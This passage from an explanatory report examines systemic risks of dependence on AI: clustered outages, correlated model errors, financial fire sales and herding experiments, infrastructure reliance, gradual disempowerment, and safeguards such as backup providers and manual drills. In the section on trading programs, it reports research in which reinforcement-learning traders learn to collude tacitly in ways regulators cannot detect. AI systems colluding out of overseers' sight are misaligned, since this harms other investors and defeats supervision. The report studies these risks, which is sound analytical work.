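Between 11 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency had outages, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Fortune's *Outage* page reports that Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about faulty services, logged 6.4 million reports in the United States in a week.

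The Associated Press reported that month in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. People had suspected AI or an attack because there were so many failures at once. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. A commentary in Fortune claims that the FAA knew 51 of its 138 systems were unsustainable, so the agency's troubles may have had an older cause.

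Unrelated failures sometimes cluster by chance. If large, well-known organisations together averaged one serious outage a week, and the outages were independent, five or more would fall in the same week about once every five years.

AI may have contributed indirectly to the US National Security Agency's outage. It has found many security flaws in existing software, and organisations are rushing to install the fixes, which can cause new faults. The US director of national intelligence blamed such a fix for the agency's outage. If rushed fixes become a common cause of failure, AI could make outages more likely even at organisations that don't use it.

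### When nobody is there to take over

The Copilot fault and the loss of Fable were tolerable largely because users could choose another model within minutes. A rough formula shows why this matters:

work left undone = (daily workload − what staff can handle) × days until the model returns or a substitute is running

Suppose an electricity company receives 10,000 calls a day. AI answers 9,000 of them and staff answer the rest. In an outage of four and a half hours, about 1,700 callers get no answer, and most of them can ring back in the evening. If the outage lasts 19 days and the company has no substitute, 171,000 calls go unanswered. If the company can switch to another model within a day, at most 9,000 do. The company can limit the damage by keeping more staff or making the model easier to replace, but it has to do so before the outage.

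Fable's withdrawal is weak evidence about services like this one, because the model had been public for only three days. Nobody had yet dismissed staff because of it or redesigned a service around it. Losing a model that a company had used for years, or all of Anthropic's models at once, would be a harder test.

Agents are also more exposed to small faults than people are. Someone who gets an error from a chatbot can ask again, but an agent may send a model hundreds of requests to finish one job. At the 1.4% average error rate of the Copilot fault, an agent that made 100 requests would have had about a 76% chance of at least one error, assuming that errors were independent. Unless an agent is built to try again or switch to another model, it might stop after moving half of a company's customer records to a new database, and someone would then have to work out which records had been moved.

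Automatic switching keeps a service running, but it can make the answers worse. Engineers may have spent months adjusting their instructions to suit one model, and its replacement may respond to them differently. The service then appears to work normally while the quality of its answers falls, which Shelby calls silent degradation and considers the most important difference between AI failures and ordinary outages. It can also happen when a provider changes a model without any interruption. For example, a lender might score every loan application on time but incorrectly for weeks before anyone noticed.

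In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and airlines cancelled flights for days. The failure didn't involve AI models, but it shows how long recovery can take when it can't be done remotely. A cloud-based AI model is easier to restore in one respect, because a repair at the provider reaches every customer at once. But people would still need to check the work of agents that stopped halfway through a job, and there might not be enough people to do this if thousands of companies needed them in the same week.

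Insurance may not cover the cost of an outage. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures at model providers for now, because so many customers could claim at once.

Substitutes can also run out of capacity. If a provider handles a share *s* of all requests and every customer moves to its competitors, the competitors' workload grows by *s*/(1 − *s*). Losing a provider with 10% of the market would add 11% to its competitors' workload, while losing one with 40% would add 67%. Few companies keep that much computing power idle. Anthropic had limited how much Fable its subscribers could use, and Willison notes that it originally gave a shortage of computing power as the reason.

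The June withdrawal hardly tested this limit. The order removed two models but left Anthropic's computers running, so the machines that had served Fable could presumably serve Opus 4.8 instead. If a data centre failed, its customers would need a substitute when less computing power was available.

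## Could AI make financial crises more likely?

AI could make a financial crisis more likely if it led many banks and funds to make the same trades at the same time. No crisis is known to have begun this way, and experiments with AI traders have produced evidence both for and against the concern. Financial instability, one of AISI's research priorities, is still the best-understood systemic risk from AI, because economists had studied how banks and markets fail together for decades before AI became a concern.

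### Five old weaknesses

The European Systemic Risk Board looks for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. In a report for its scientific committee, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, list five sources of systemic risk and ask which features of AI could make each one worse. Some of their answers are:

| Source of risk | What it means | How AI could make it worse |
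|---|---|---|
| Liquidity mismatch | A bank or fund owes money that people can demand at once, but has put it into things that take time to sell | People who lose trust in a widely used model rush to undo decisions based on it |
| Common exposure | One event can cost many institutions money | Similar models lead them to hold similar investments |
| Interconnectedness | Institutions depend on each other, so trouble spreads | A few AI providers become hubs for the whole system |
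| Lack of substitutes | Very few suppliers provide a critical service | Changing provider is expensive, and users have stopped consulting other sources |
| Leverage | Institutions invest borrowed money, which magnifies losses | Fast, similar reactions strengthen booms and busts |

Cecchetti and colleagues connect only one feature of AI, difficulty of monitoring, with all five. A bank can hold extra cash against a danger it knows about, but AI can hide how much firms have in common. They compare this to the insurer AIG in 2008, whose ties across the financial system were mostly hidden even from the firms dealing with it. When AIG got into difficulty, those firms rushed to close their positions.

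Overreliance on AI adds to the risk more slowly. Investors come to trust a model that outperforms them in good years, and they may take bigger risks on its advice. But the model is trained on past data, which contain few disasters, so it may underestimate the chance of another. If most firms share the same low estimate, they will all have to correct it at once when bad news arrives.

The analysis identifies possibilities but doesn't measure them. The report's summary, first drafted by Google's NotebookLM, lists the features of AI "in order of importance", but according to the more cautious main text, a feature linked to two sources of risk could be more dangerous than one linked to four.

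Cecchetti and colleagues also point out that financial firms thought alike before AI. Their staff learned the same theories from the same textbooks, and four suppliers provide more than half of firms' financial risk-management software. AI adds to the danger only to the extent that it makes firms more alike or makes them react faster.

### A fire sale, step by step

In a fire sale, owners who need money quickly sell for whatever they can get. Suppose the price of a carmaker's bonds falls by 1% for every £100 million that investors sell.

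1. The carmaker reports poor results. Forty pension funds use similar AI models to read company news, and all the models recommend selling £5 million of the bonds. The funds sell £200 million in one afternoon, and the price falls by 2%.
2. Ten hedge funds each own £100 million of the same bonds, which they bought with £20 million of their investors' money and £80 million of loans. Their lenders don't let them hold more than five times their own money. After the fall, each fund's bonds are worth £98 million. It still owes £80 million, so only £18 million is its own, and it may hold no more than £90 million of bonds. It has to sell £8 million.
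3. The ten hedge funds sell £80 million between them, and the price falls by another 0.8%. This puts them over the limit again, so they sell about £29 million more, then £10 million, and so on.

The price ends up about 3.2% lower. The hedge funds may not have used AI, and may have thought the carmaker was sound.

With 25 such hedge funds instead of ten, the total fall would be about 10%, and each fund would lose about two-fifths of its own money. Two and a half times as many funds would add more than six times as much damage, because each sale forces everyone else to sell more.

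AI matters in this example partly because the pension funds' models responded to the news in the same way. If they had responded differently from one another, some funds might have bought while others sold, and the price might hardly have moved. Speed also matters, because if everyone sold before other investors had time to look for bargains, each £100 million of sales might lower the price by 2% instead of 1%. Even with only ten hedge funds, the total fall would then be about 11%.

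In reality, bargain hunters often reverse such falls. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, futures on a leading index of American shares fell suddenly. Cecchetti and colleagues note that prices have recovered quickly after flash crashes so far, and that only a few institutions have suffered. A fund that had to sell at the bottom still loses money, but such losses become systemic only if they reach the banks and force them to lend less.

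### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Economists say that traders herd when they set aside their own information to copy others. Cipriani and Guarino tested financial professionals for herding in a 2009 experiment. In the US Federal Reserve research paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated the test with language models.

The experiment used 32 AI traders in four sessions of eight. Each trader's decision was the average response of four models: Llama 3 70B, Nova Pro and two versions of Claude. A trader had to decide what to do with an asset of unknown value after seeing the earlier trades and a private hint about what it was worth.

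Say the asset will be worth either £100 or nothing, and each hint is right 70% of the time. The price starts at £50. Two traders have bought, and the third receives a bad hint.

In one version of the experiment, the price always reflects everything that earlier trades reveal, so the two purchases raise it to about £84. The third trader can infer that there have been two good hints and one bad one, which makes the asset worth £70, and should therefore sell. Copying earlier traders is never profitable in this version, because the price already includes what they know.

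In the other version, the dealer who sets the price thinks there is only a 14% chance that any given trade comes from someone with information, so the dealer raises the price to only about £56. The traders know the real figure is 95%. The third trader should value the asset at about £68 and buy it despite the bad hint, so herding is the sensible choice.

The models made more rational decisions than people had, relying mainly on their own hints instead of market trends. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. They also found that the models have inherited some human biases and can be induced to herd when herding is optimal. They note that even rational herding could affect financial stability.

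This is good evidence against the idea that AI traders will blindly copy each other, although the models were already old by late 2026. The human standard was also fairly high, since Cipriani and Guarino's professionals seldom herded when it wasn't profitable and herded less than theory predicted when it was. Liu, who discussed the paper at a workshop co-hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, stressed that both steps of the usual argument are uncertain, because AI could increase or reduce herding and herding could make markets more or less stable.

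A more serious limitation is that the experiment gives every trader a separate hint. In the fire sale, the pension funds all sold because their models interpreted the same news in the same way, not because they copied one another. If nine traders each have an independent hint that is right 70% of the time, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If all nine get their hint from the same model, they will be wrong together 30% of the time, however rationally each uses it. The simulated market of Ross and colleagues, described earlier, is closer to the fire sale. Its AI traders kept prices accurate until they all received the same misleading comments.

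### Trading programs that learn to collude

AI traders might also act alike because they have learned to cooperate. In slides on their study, Hansen and Lee cite work on this by Dou and colleagues.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several traders know more than everyone else about an asset's value. Suppose a share sells for £100 and two funds know it is worth £110. If both buy quickly, the price jumps before either has bought much. They would make more money if both bought slowly, but each would do better still by buying quickly while the other held back. The traders in the simulation were programs that use reinforcement learning, meaning they try different actions and gradually favour those that have earned the most. The programs ended up making higher profits than they would have by competing, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

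The programs learned to trade cautiously in two ways. In some markets, they learned to hold back as long as the price behaved as expected, and to trade aggressively for a while if the price suggested that a rival had stopped holding back. In others, a program that traded aggressively and had an unlucky loss would give up on the strategy and never gather the data showing that it usually worked. When all the programs made this mistake, they all traded cautiously and profited. A regulator would find no evidence of a conspiracy in either case.

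The best-known figures on collusion between programs come from software that sets shop prices. In a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, two such programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. If one cut its price, the other did the same, and both then gradually raised their prices again. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this in a simple, stable market. Real markets change constantly, which should make collusion harder to learn, although companies can train trading programs in simulations first.

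Collusion is less likely than shared mistakes to cause a crisis, because it ordinarily just takes money from other investors. It could still make a fire sale worse, because when colluding traders hold back, there are fewer buyers and each sale lowers the price more. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has raised broader concerns since 2024. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports a speech in which Hall warned that AI traders could collude without detection or amplify shocks from elsewhere. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall repeated the warning in November 2026 and added that such agents could threaten the supply of liquidity.

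### What the Bank of England thinks

The Financial Policy Committee, which is responsible for spotting threats to the British financial system, has become more worried about AI over the past year. In October 2025, Hall told members of parliament that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from the use of AI in markets at that point, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons). The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) described the risks as likely to grow, "potentially rapidly", as firms planned to use more advanced AI. The committee asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

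The latest assessment is the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November. It warns that common technologies and providers are making the financial system more interconnected, and that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the Bank's committee's concern that, in markets and deposits, agents responding to similar information could move money faster than banks and regulators can react, even if every agent does exactly what its owner wants.

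AI agents that move savings to whichever account pays the most interest could cause a run on a healthy bank. For example, a bank might have £10 billion of deposits and be able to raise £1.5 billion in cash within a day. If customers holding £2 billion of those deposits used such agents and a rival offered a better rate, the agents could all ask to withdraw that money the same afternoon. Each customer would gain a little by moving, but the bank couldn't pay them all that day. When news of the delay spread, customers without agents might start to withdraw their money too. Some institutions have already restricted other companies' automated access to customers' accounts.

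The committee still considers the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited. Its report also describes a danger that doesn't require AI. In many government bond markets, hedge funds are using a lot of borrowed money to follow similar strategies. Their sales seem to have contributed to a recent rise in French government borrowing costs, although the effects on other markets were small. The hedge funds in the fire-sale example behaved the same way, and AI could add to the problem by giving more investors the same reason to sell at the start.

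The Bank is also concerned about how companies are paying for AI. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that large technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year. Investors could lose heavily if AI earns less than they expect, even if no bank uses AI.

### Reasons for doubt

Two funds with the same foundation model won't necessarily make the same trades, because they can give it different data and instructions. A pension fund investing for thirty years also has less reason to sell on a bad day than a hedge fund that has to report its results every month. These differences should make a shared mistake less likely to set off a fire sale, but they do less to stop one that has already begun, because falling prices force funds to sell regardless of what their models recommend. The ten hedge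 funds all had to sell because they held the same bonds and had similar loans.

Good experimental evidence supports the objection that AI herds less than people do, and less herding could make crises caused by panic less common. But a market can have fewer small bubbles and still be exposed to a rare shared error, just as the hospitals' shared model failed less often but everywhere at once.

Financial firms mostly use AI for other things. Cecchetti and colleagues report that EU banks use it most often for customer support, detecting fraud and money laundering, and sorting clients or transactions into groups. Asset managers mainly use it to help people make investment decisions. The few funds that advertise AI have performed no better or worse than others, and some investors have withdrawn their money, so there is no sign yet of a rush to copy them.

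This is the strongest reason to think the danger is small today, but it may not last. Business Quarter gives figures from a survey the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. Among the firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. The figures don't show how much money the agents control, which matters more than how many firms have them. An agent that can refund a customer £50 and one that can sell £50 million of bonds might both count as acting within set limits.

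Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, doubts that human approval will remain a practical safeguard for everything AI agents do. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes her as saying that existing frameworks were "not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

### What supervisors can't see

Regulators use stress tests to estimate how banks would fare in a hypothetical crisis. These tests usually include the money that banks owe each other, but Cecchetti and colleagues warn that they are poor at capturing links between banks that owe each other nothing but rely on the same AI model. A bank may not know about such a link, since employees can use AI without permission or without realising that it is built into their software. AI companies are also mostly outside financial regulators' authority, except where rules for critical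 suppliers apply, and many are based abroad.

Supervisors therefore depend heavily on what firms tell them. In a shorter version of their report, Cecchetti and colleagues warn that this dependence could get worse if supervisors have to buy AI tools from the industry rather than develop their own. Before the 2007–09 financial crisis, authorities relied too much on the industry's assurances about complex derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets.

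Public data can't fill the gap. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) studied 809 American financial institutions and concluded that the banking system is becoming "algorithmically coupled". But it counted a bank as using generative AI if the bank's official filings mentioned certain keywords, and its main measure treated banks of similar size as connected. It found that banks tended to be more profitable when similar-sized banks adopted AI. That could be true even if no two banks used the same model, so the finding provides very little evidence about whether banks would fail together.

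Central banks are trying to learn more from simulations. The Bank of England told lawmakers in April 2026 that it was testing for herding, and rejected their charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, as Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports. The Bank is also working with Germany's central bank on BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), in which language models manage investments in an artificial market. Its aims are to compare the models with simpler trading programs, find out what makes them act alike and see whether they amplify a shock.

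Such experiments can show how a particular model behaves, but estimating the chance of a real fire sale also requires knowing who uses that model. In the carmaker example, a supervisor would need to know that ten hedge funds had borrowed to buy the same bonds, and that forty pension funds were using similar models to read the news. The Bank of England already tracks how much hedge funds borrow, but it has no comparable record of which investors' decisions depend on the same AI model.

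## Could dependence on AI lead to a catastrophe?

Dependence on AI could plausibly contribute to a severe disaster, but nobody has shown that it would cause one from which humanity could never recover. Power grids, water supplies and telephone networks do not yet rely on general-purpose AI so heavily that they would stop without it. The arguments for a catastrophe therefore assume that organisations keep handing work over to AI. If they do, essential services might all fail within a day, or people might gradually lose their influence over how society is run while every service keeps working.

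### Disaster and permanent loss

Survivors can rebuild after a disaster that kills thousands of people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish such recoverable disasters from three permanent outcomes: the death of every human being, a collapse that leaves no means of restoring a viable civilisation, and a lasting loss of people's influence over civilisation's direction. A society could recover without rebuilding the institutions it has today. They also insist that every step towards a permanent outcome needs its own evidence. Evidence that a fault can spread, for example, doesn't show that attempts to stop it and then to recover would fail.

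The AI Security Institute uses "catastrophic" for something less extreme, warning that overdependence on AI for critical decisions could create "catastrophic vulnerabilities such as accidents or widespread system failures". Even a national blackout would normally be recoverable. The institute gives the possibility of such failures as a reason to study the subject and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

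### If several services failed together

The argument for a sudden catastrophe has three premises:

1. AI runs several kinds of critical infrastructure, which stop without it.
2. One fault or attack can disable the AI in all of them at once.
3. Each service needs the others in order to restart.

If all three were true, engineers would need telephones to restore the power, but they couldn't restore the telephones without power. A fault that any one industry could have repaired in hours might then last for weeks.

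There is little evidence that AI already runs such services. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries. Operational technology is the equipment that controls physical things such as valves and circuit breakers. According to the guidance, the AI close to the machinery typically consists of predictive models, which might warn that a pump will soon need repair, while operators typically use language models in their business offices. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, but operators may not all follow this advice.

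California's grid operator has gone further than most in using AI. Power plants and transmission companies send it requests to take equipment out of service, and AI agents now check more than 500 of these in under eight minutes each night. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that human reviewers still make the final decisions. The reviews for one day take around 40 hours of analysts' time, or about one working day for five people, so the operator could probably cope without the agents for a while. Khuhro's company sells the system, so it has an incentive to emphasise how much the system does.

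Water utilities seem to depend on AI even less. Nearly 70% of employees at DC Water, Washington's water utility, use AI tools, but AWWA's *An AI series* (2026) describes repetitive office work, such as tracking who on a list still needs a call. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026) surveyed 100 people in the industry and found that only 2% of utilities used AI at scale. The survey was small, but the true figure would have to be much higher to suggest that utilities depend heavily on AI.

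Telecommunications companies have automated more, though estimates conflict. TM Forum, an industry association, rates networks from Level 0 (manual) to Level 5 (fully autonomous). Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that TM Forum places most operators between Levels 2 and 3, and that about 32% have introduced generative AI into running their networks. But the consulting firm Accenture found 79% of operators still at Level 0 or 1. The two estimates are unlikely to both be right, and TM Forum admits that its rating method is too subjective. A high level doesn't mean that a language model runs the network, since much network automation uses other software.

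AI is increasingly acting by itself. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* examined about 177,000 publicly available tools that connect AI agents to other software. Tools that let agents take actions, rather than read or analyse information, rose from 24% to 65% of downloads in 16 months. But 90% of downloads were for software development and other IT work. The figures don't cover private tools, such as a grid operator's.

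The evidence for a common fault is better, but it mostly concerns office work. The AI Agent Index (2025) found that most of 30 leading agents rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A fault in one of these could interrupt office work at a power company and a water company at the same time without affecting the predictive models that monitor their generators and pumps. A shared equipment supplier is a more likely link between the machines themselves. Manufacturers increasingly build AI into industrial devices, and CISA notes that some of these may need an internet connection to function. A bad update from one supplier could reach many utilities, much as CrowdStrike's reached many airlines.

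An attacker might also target the shared service. The advocacy group ARI (2026) warns that an attack could take AI services offline, or leave them apparently working while malicious code spreads. It argues that no company can defend against this alone, because the weaknesses cross company boundaries. That is a good reason to expect that one attack could harm many customers at once. Whether power, water and telephones would all stop depends on how much control those services had handed to AI.

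The premise about recovery is the least studied. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI agents manage parts of an electricity grid sensibly but without coordination, and together cause a blackout that halts hospitals, transport and communications. This shows how other services depend on electricity, but for the argument to hold, engineers must also be unable to restore electricity without those services.

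Suppose mobile phone masts have eight hours of battery power. If engineers can restart the grid in six hours, the phones keep working throughout the blackout, but if the restart takes twelve, the engineers lose their phones partway through and may need even longer. Each outage delays recovery from the other only when repairs take longer than the reserves last and nobody has another way to communicate.

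On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, for reasons unrelated to AI. Many people also lost mobile service, but engineers had restored electricity almost everywhere by the next morning. This is some evidence that grids can recover while other services are failing. However, France and Morocco helped by sending electricity across their borders, which they couldn't have done if the same fault had blacked them out too.

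### When nothing breaks

The argument for a gradual catastrophe is that institutions hand work to AI because it is cheaper or better. People then lose the ability to do the work and the bargaining power that came from being needed for it. Eventually, returning the work to people would cost so much that nobody tries.

A telephone company might replace 1,000 engineers with AI and save £60 million a year. Ten years later, many of those engineers would have retired or forgotten what they knew. Returning to human staff would cost the company £60 million a year plus the cost of training them, while its competitors kept their savings and charged lower prices. The company could still switch back, but doing so might put it out of business.

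Some of this has begun. China Mobile reports that automation has cut the staff needed to operate and maintain its network by more than 30%. But the evidence on lost skills is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed, and one company's smaller workforce is weak evidence that people in general are losing bargaining power.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller harms slowly weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from. Most earlier writing on the subject imagined a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing control.

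Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, so regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Overreliance is only part of this story, which also includes propaganda, surveillance and biological weapons. Those would be dangerous even if everybody relied on AI appropriately.

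Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more connected. COVID-19, for example, began in one region and disrupted economies worldwide. The pandemic shows how fast harm can spread, but not that recovery would fail. The world economy was growing again in 2021, and international connections also helped scientists develop and distribute vaccines.

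Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that dependence on AI could lead to a catastrophe without any collapse. They argue that governments and economies serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions can't function without human work. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers can't ignore its population entirely. If AI supplied the income, the administration and the security forces, the government could ignore its population more easily.

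The change could spread from one part of society to another. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, making it easier to replace more workers. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might live better than today but have less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, they might struggle to afford food or energy because AI-run businesses could pay more for the same land and fuel.

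This problem goes well beyond overreliance, because people would lose influence even if the AI were perfectly reliable and never had an outage. Better AI would make it worse by giving employers and governments more reason to replace people. Keeping spare radiologists for an outage protects patients, but it wouldn't restore citizens' influence over a government that no longer needed their taxes.

The evidence for this mechanism comes mainly from analogy. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and so have less need to answer to their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, so good institutions may need to come first. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that AI differs from earlier machines because it could replace human thinking across nearly all fields. However, they report that labour has received about 60% of US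 national income for over a century, which is no sign that the economy has begun to do without people.

### Would people stop it in time?

Societies often learn from small failures. After the US government's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026, European executives soon explained how they spread their risk across suppliers. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes matters worse but neglect the resistance that would slow it. People who are losing their jobs or political influence are likely to organise, and governments may respond.

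Kulveit and colleagues consider such remedies and reply that some could shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state pays an income to people who have lost their jobs, they become dependent on the state just as it stops depending on them. This is a good objection to relying on that remedy alone, but it doesn't show that every remedy would fail. Resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI might cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

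Societies find it harder to adapt when nobody notices a failure. A blackout prompts an inquiry, but a gradual loss of human influence might look like prosperity for years. Societies also differ in how well they adapt. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a way to assess how vulnerable and resilient a country is to risks from advanced AI.

Manual controls are a stronger safeguard against the sudden catastrophe. CISA and its partners tell operators to make sure that AI-enabled processes can return to conventional automation or manual control. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* reports that one research firm tracked 50 telecommunications operators and found that none had removed the human reviewer who handles exceptional cases. But CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to work without it. Reviewers who spend all day approving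 an AI system's proposals may be unable to run the network without it, and even if they can, there may be too few of them.

Competition has a similar limit. It gives customers another AI supplier when one fails, as it did when Fable 5 disappeared, but it doesn't necessarily preserve an alternative to AI. A country could have five excellent AI suppliers and still have no engineers left. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition drives the handover to AI, because a company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't.

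No AI failure has yet caused a disaster of this kind. This is evidence against the claim that a catastrophe is already overdue, but it is weaker evidence about future risk. If the chance of a disaster were 10% a year, there would be about a two-in-three chance of going four years without one. Essential services have also depended very little on AI until now, so the record is a poor guide to what would happen if they came to depend on it heavily.

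The theory is useful only if a long period without a catastrophe could count against it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. If all of these rose for many years while ordinary people kept their incomes and political influence, the argument would look much weaker.

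### What would make a loss permanent?

A long failure of power and water could kill a great many people, but it would leave most knowledge and equipment intact, so the survivors could rebuild. The argument for a sudden collapse therefore needs a further premise to show that the collapse would be permanent, such as damage so widespread and prolonged that no region could help another. Kasirzadeh supplies something like this by adding wars and a society already near breaking point. Those factors contribute most to the collapse in that scenario, and dependence on AI becomes one contributor among several.

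The slow loss could be harder to reverse, because the people who would have to reverse it are losing influence. Rehiring its engineers would be too costly for the telephone company alone, but a government could require every company to rehire engineers, or could itself pay for their training. The loss would become permanent only if no group of people had enough power left to change course.

Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen, partly because a government with advanced AI might be able to predict protests and stop them before they had any effect. Many countries have recovered from dictatorship, but their dictators needed soldiers who would obey and workers who would turn up, so history can't settle whether people could recover from rulers who need neither. Smaller reversals might provide some early evidence. If companies that replaced their staff with AI later tried to rehire people,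 researchers could measure how long it took, what it cost, and whether it became harder the longer the companies had waited.

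## What reduces dependence and correlated failure?

An organisation can protect itself against most outages by arranging a second AI supplier. Errors that many models share are harder to guard against, because the check has to come from something that doesn't make the same errors, such as a person or a fixed table of drug doses. Other safeguards need information that no single organisation has, such as how many others rely on the same model or backup.

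### A second provider

With automatic switching, software sends each request to one company's model and tries another company's if the first returns an error or takes too long. If each model is unavailable 1% of the time and their outages are independent, both are unavailable at the same time for about 53 minutes a year, compared with more than three and a half days for one alone. The main drawback is having to test every important task on both models, and again whenever either company updates its model. The benefit shrinks if both models run in the same cloud, which is one reason to spread computing across suppliers too. Form3, a British payments company, runs its services on several clouds at once, according to Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. Regulators also want the EU's clearing houses to use more than one cloud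 supplier, as Alexander (2026) reports in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*.

Many financial firms already use models from more than one AI company. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76% of the firms surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's, an average of about 1.8 of these companies per firm. But a bank that uses one model for customer service and another for writing code can't rely on either as a backup for the other until it has tested swapping them.

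Switching doesn't catch wrong answers, because the software reacts only to error messages and delays. Suppose a hospital has a second model check every dose the first recommends. In 1,000 prescriptions, each model gets 20 wrong. Ten of these are the same mistake, because both models mix up two drugs with similar names. The models give different doses in 20 cases, and a pharmacist who looks into them finds ten errors by the first model. Its other ten wrong doses reach patients because the second model gave the same answers. If the models' mistakes were independent, the second model would miss fewer than one of the first model's 20 errors on average. A table of maximum doses might catch some of the ten shared errors, because it doesn't depend on either model.

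### A model on the premises

A hospital can also keep an open-weight model on its own computers. The copy would keep working if the usual supplier went bankrupt, the internet connection failed or a government ordered a withdrawal like the one in June 2026. But the hospital has to buy processors that may sit idle for most of the year and employ someone who can run them.

The reserve can be smaller and weaker than the main system if it only has to do urgent work. The electricity company's AI answers 9,000 calls a day. If one in ten reports a danger, such as a fallen cable, the reserve needs to handle only 900. Planning to rent processors in an emergency would be cheaper but much less reliable, since other customers would want them on the same day.

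There is little published evidence on how well such reserves work in a real outage. They are also a poor defence against shared errors, because open-weight models were among those that gave the same wrong answers in the studies described earlier.

### Practising without AI

British financial firms already have to plan for losing a system. Under the rules Shelby describes, a firm must identify its important services, decide how much disruption to each would be tolerable, list what each depends on, and show that it could stay within those limits in a severe but plausible scenario. The rules cover AI like any other technology, but Shelby suspects that many firms leave it out because the staff who assess AI models and the staff who plan for disruption rarely share records.

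To catch silent degradation, Shelby also wants firms to decide in advance how inaccurate a service can become before they treat it as having failed. A lender might recheck 200 loan decisions by hand each week and have staff make the decisions again if more than ten were wrong.

A fallback plan can look complete on paper even though the only employee who knew the old procedure has left. Drills expose such gaps, but service may be worse during a drill. By the figures from the Swedish breast-screening trial, a clinic that read 100 women's scans without AI on each practice day would miss about one cancer every seven practice days that it would have found with AI. It could recover most of these cancers by running the AI on the same scans the next morning, and the comparison would show how well its staff read scans unaided.

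Aviation offers some evidence about what to practise. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and working out which step came next. The study was small, but it suggests a hospital drill should include difficult diagnoses as well as the paper forms.

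### Answering before the AI does

Some interfaces hide the AI's answer until users have entered their own. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design with 199 people, along with one that made users wait for the AI's answer and one that showed it only if they asked. As a group, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the answer and an explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so users may switch the safeguard off if a company lets them.

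The dermatologists described earlier committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, but still often abandoned a correct one when the AI contradicted it. The experiment can't show whether committing first helped, because no group saw the AI's answer before giving their own.

Recording the first answers also helps a hospital notice problems with the AI. If doctors usually disagree with the AI in 10% of cases and the figure doubles the day after an update, the hospital has good reason to suspect the update. If giving a first answer adds 30 seconds per scan, a radiologist who reads 200 scans a day would spend an extra 100 minutes. Asking for a first answer on a random tenth of the scans would take ten minutes and still warn the hospital of problems, though it would do less to keep the radiologist in practice.

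### What no single firm can see

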